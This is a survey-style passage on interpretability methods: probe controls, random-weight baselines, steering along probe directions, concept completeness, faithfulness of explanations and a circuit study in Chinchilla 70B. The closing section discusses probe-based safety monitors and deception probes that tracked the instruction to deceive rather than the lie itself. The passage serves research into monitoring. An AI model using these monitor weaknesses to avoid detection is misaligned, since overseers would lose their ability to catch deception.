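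A control is more informative if it tests for a shortcut the probe could plausibly use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model when inserted into another run. Early activations help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

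### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights.

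| Method | Result on random networks |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output | The maps can still look plausible |
| Probes | They recover some information with surprisingly high accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoders | Some latents appear interpretable |
| Circuit discovery, which looks for a small part of a network that produces a behaviour | Small networks yield several incompatible circuits |
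| Causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm | Existing methods can find a match, according to a mathematical proof |

Their remedy is a statistical test. Researchers apply the method to the trained network and record a score, T, such as a probe's accuracy. They then repeat the whole analysis on B copies of the network with random weights. The p-value, which is small when random networks rarely do as well as the trained one, is

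p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T)/(B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, an early language model, with 20 random copies. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes the usual 5% threshold only if it beats every copy.

Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but no layer passed the test. A random network probably still preserves information about which words a review contains, and a word like "awful" predicts sentiment without further processing. The trained model's advantage over random copies grew in later layers, so a larger test might find a real effect there. Probes for part of speech passed only in the middle layers.

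Méloux and colleagues also repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test on place names with Pythia-160M, this time randomising the layers but keeping the learned word embeddings. The embeddings alone predicted locations far better than guessing, but the trained model's last layers clearly did better than the randomised ones. The size of the gain is unclear because the R² values in the text are inconsistent.

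Testing a whole library this way takes many more random copies. For 100 probes, a simple correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5% threshold by 100, so no probe can pass with fewer than 1,999 copies. Making that many is feasible for BERT but not for a model with 70 billion parameters. Comparisons between sizes also need a separate baseline for each model, since a wider random network may also give a probe more features to use.

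### Reading a direction and pushing along it

A probe that beats its controls could still read information the model ignores. To test this, researchers can steer along the probe's direction by replacing the activation h with

h + a·‖h‖·w

Here w is a direction of length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, and a sets the strength of the push. If pushing along a "true" direction makes the model favour true answers, the model's later layers respond to that direction.

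The best direction for reading a concept may differ from the best one for changing it. Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently. The concept raises the first by 2 and the second by 1, on average, but among examples of the same class the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. One family of probes divides each average difference by the variance plus a constant λ:

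| λ | Weights, up to scale | AUROC, if scores follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 0.84 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.83 |
| Very large | (2, 1) | 0.80 |

The best probe relies mostly on the second number because the first is noisy. But the concept changes the activation by (2, 1), so pushing the activation along the probe's direction, (1, 2), imitates that change poorly. We can recover (2, 1) from the best probe by multiplying each of its weights by the variance of the corresponding number.

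Sadeghi and Becker compared probing and steering along this kind of family in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. Their truth labels came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, and their sentiment labels from 2,000 Yelp reviews. Stronger steering disturbs the model more, so they compared directions at strengths that changed its next-token predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

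For both concepts and all three models, the best probe had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of averages. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of averages. On truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. On sentiment, the two steered about equally well. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the best steering direction lay on the expected side of the best probe, or level with it, in 59 of 60 cases.

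A library of the best probes can therefore be accurate but describe directions that have little effect on the model. A probe that steers badly also doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the concept, because the model may use it along a somewhat different direction. A fair test of whether the model uses the concept should also try steering with the difference of averages.

The results for a third concept, "unknown", show why steering needs its own control. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 factual questions, allowing "I don't know" as an answer, and collected one main answer and five sampled answers to each. If none of the six answers was correct, they classed a wrong main answer as uncertain when it recurred in at most two samples and confident when it recurred in at least four. They then steered the models towards "unknown". The table shows how much more often the models declined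 to answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen 9B | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma 12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

The random direction had much less effect at the same level of disturbance, so the effect depends on the direction and not just on the size of the disturbance. The label "unknown" is less well supported, because the models declined most questions even without steering. The direction therefore mainly separates questions they will decline from ones they will answer correctly, and it may represent "about to decline" more than missing knowledge.

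These models come from three families, so the differences between them can't show the effect of size. Steering also shows only that a model can respond to a direction. To find out whether the model normally relies on that direction, researchers have to remove the information and see whether performance drops, as Grant and Wang did for fact recall. Even this test can miss real use, because other parts of the network may compensate for the removed part and leave the output almost unchanged. Méloux and colleagues describe this as the "hydra effect".

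### How much of the output the concepts recover

Steering tests one direction at a time. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a score for a whole set of concepts. They replace the activations at one layer with the concept scores, train a small network to turn those scores back into activations, and let the rest of the original model finish the computation. The completeness score is

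(accuracy from concept scores − chance accuracy)/(model's accuracy − chance accuracy)

If the model's accuracy is 90%, accuracy from the concept scores alone is 70%, and guessing gives 50%, completeness is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5. This means the library recovers half of the model's advantage over guessing.

Completeness can differ greatly from coverage by count. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that reports whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no concepts are present. With ten concepts, a library that reads nine of them perfectly has 90% coverage but a completeness of 0, because the missing concept can always reverse the answer. Adding the tenth raises completeness to 1. Yeh and colleagues divide credit in such cases by averaging how much each concept raises completeness across every order in which the concepts could be added to the library. With two concepts, each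 gets half the credit.

Yeh and colleagues learned four concepts from a small image-style network adapted to text, and these had a completeness of 0.97 on film reviews. When they added five short passages typical of the harshest concept, such as complaints about wasted time, to each review, the average predicted score fell from 0.516 to 0.103. This drop is stronger evidence than completeness alone, although the task has only two possible answers and a few words often decide it.

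Completeness can be high even when the concept-based version doesn't match the model, because the score compares their accuracies rather than their individual answers. If both are 90% accurate, completeness is 1, but they could disagree on up to 20% of inputs. The small network between the concept scores and the activations can also compute something the model does not. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) makes a similar criticism of a different completeness score. A model that chooses a rule using only information from named concepts would get a high score, even if a person couldn't tell why it chose that rule.

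Learned dictionaries have a mathematical link to completeness. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) measures the error that remains when the best possible function predicts the model's outputs from concept scores, and proves that

completeness error ≤ L × reconstruction error

L is the largest factor by which the rest of the model can magnify a change in the activation. Reducing the dictionary's reconstruction error therefore lowers the upper bound on the output error. But if L is 20 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, that bound is 2, which may be too loose to be useful.

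No published study appears to report Yeh and colleagues' score for language models of different sizes. The nearest result comes from *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), which reports that when models have concepts built in during training, their predictions depend substantially on those concepts.

Under this formula, completeness falls if a model becomes more accurate while predictions from a fixed library's concept scores do not. Suppose a larger model raises accuracy on the earlier task from 90% to 98%. If predictions from the concept scores are still 70% accurate, completeness falls from 0.5 to 0.42. Refitted probes would have to raise that 70% to 74% to keep completeness at 0.5. They might do so, but not if the larger model's extra accuracy comes from concepts missing from the list.

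### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to match a model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also closely match the model's activations at each layer. Suppose a network adds two numbers and then triples the sum, while an explanation triples each number and then adds. For inputs of 2 and 1, both return 9, but the network's intermediate value is 3 and the explanation's are 6 and 3. If someone changes the network's 3 to 5, it returns 15, and the explanation has no step that corresponds to the change.

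Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to give an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. A probe library doesn't provide one, however accurate it is. Its probes can detect "harmful" at layer 10 and "refusal" at layer 20, but they don't show how the model gets from one to the other. Wang similarly requires an explanation to predict the system's next state.

Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether a single correct explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. Méloux and colleagues doubt that the available evidence usually supports only one explanation. If either of two pathways can produce an answer alone, a circuit containing either one will pass the usual tests. They want researchers to specify which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may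 take and how to measure its errors, then report how many different explanations do equally well.

Requiring an explanation to match the model's intermediate steps rules out some explanations that match only its outputs. But it doesn't determine how to divide an activation into named concepts, because any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well would pass a layer-by-layer comparison, whichever latents it has.

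### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

An early attempt to explain the steps inside a large model had mixed results. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, finds the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified the answer's text.

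Smaller Chinchilla models could not reliably choose the letter of the correct answer. When Lieberum and colleagues scored the letters, the 1B and 7B models were right 25% and 26% of the time, about the same as guessing among four options, while the 70B model was right 68% of the time. The 7B model scored 32% when they scored the text of the answers instead. An explanation built on the 7B model therefore could not have described how a model chooses the correct letter.

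They looked for the parts of the model that most directly raise the score of the correct letter. Each part was either an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. Of the 5,200 parts, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. To check these 45, they saved their activations while the model answered one question and inserted them while it answered another. The model then mostly gave the first question's letter.

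This kind of test finds only a cross-section of the computation, because activations inserted near the end can determine the answer regardless of how the model produced them. Lieberum and colleagues traced some earlier steps, including one in which a head carries information from the text of the right answer to the final token, but left the question of how the model identifies that answer for later work.

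They then asked what the heads that pick out the right letter represent. They could compress the signals that direct these heads' attention to three dimensions without reducing performance, and guessed that the dimensions meant "Nth item in a list". This guess still held when they changed the punctuation and when they removed the introductory sentence. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance, so part of what it encoded was apparently specific to those four letters.

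The methods for finding the relevant parts worked on a model far larger than those in earlier studies, but the description of what those parts represent only partly held for questions other than the original ones. Later work has not solved this problem. In their review, Méloux and colleagues report that circuits often fail to generalise and can change with small choices in the experiment, and that some researchers now test circuits statistically.

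### What a monitor needs

Someone who runs a safety monitor can reply that none of this matters if the monitor catches harmful requests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree, since the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. They suggest that a less precise explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering, but that guarantees about safety-critical systems may require much more precision.

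The reply is strongest when the concept is a property of the text. A request for counterfeiting instructions is harmful whether or not the model uses the direction that the probe reads. The monitor's error rate on a defined set of traffic also has a single correct value, which researchers can estimate from labelled examples without choosing between rival explanations. They can test a refitted probe on each larger model in the same way.

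The case for probes is weaker when the concept concerns what the model itself is doing. Kumar's deception probes, for example, seemed to detect the instruction to deceive rather than the deception, and more examples of instructed lies would not have revealed this. To trust such a probe on uninstructed lies, a team would need labelled examples of them, which are hard to collect, or evidence that the model uses the direction the probe reads when producing such lies.
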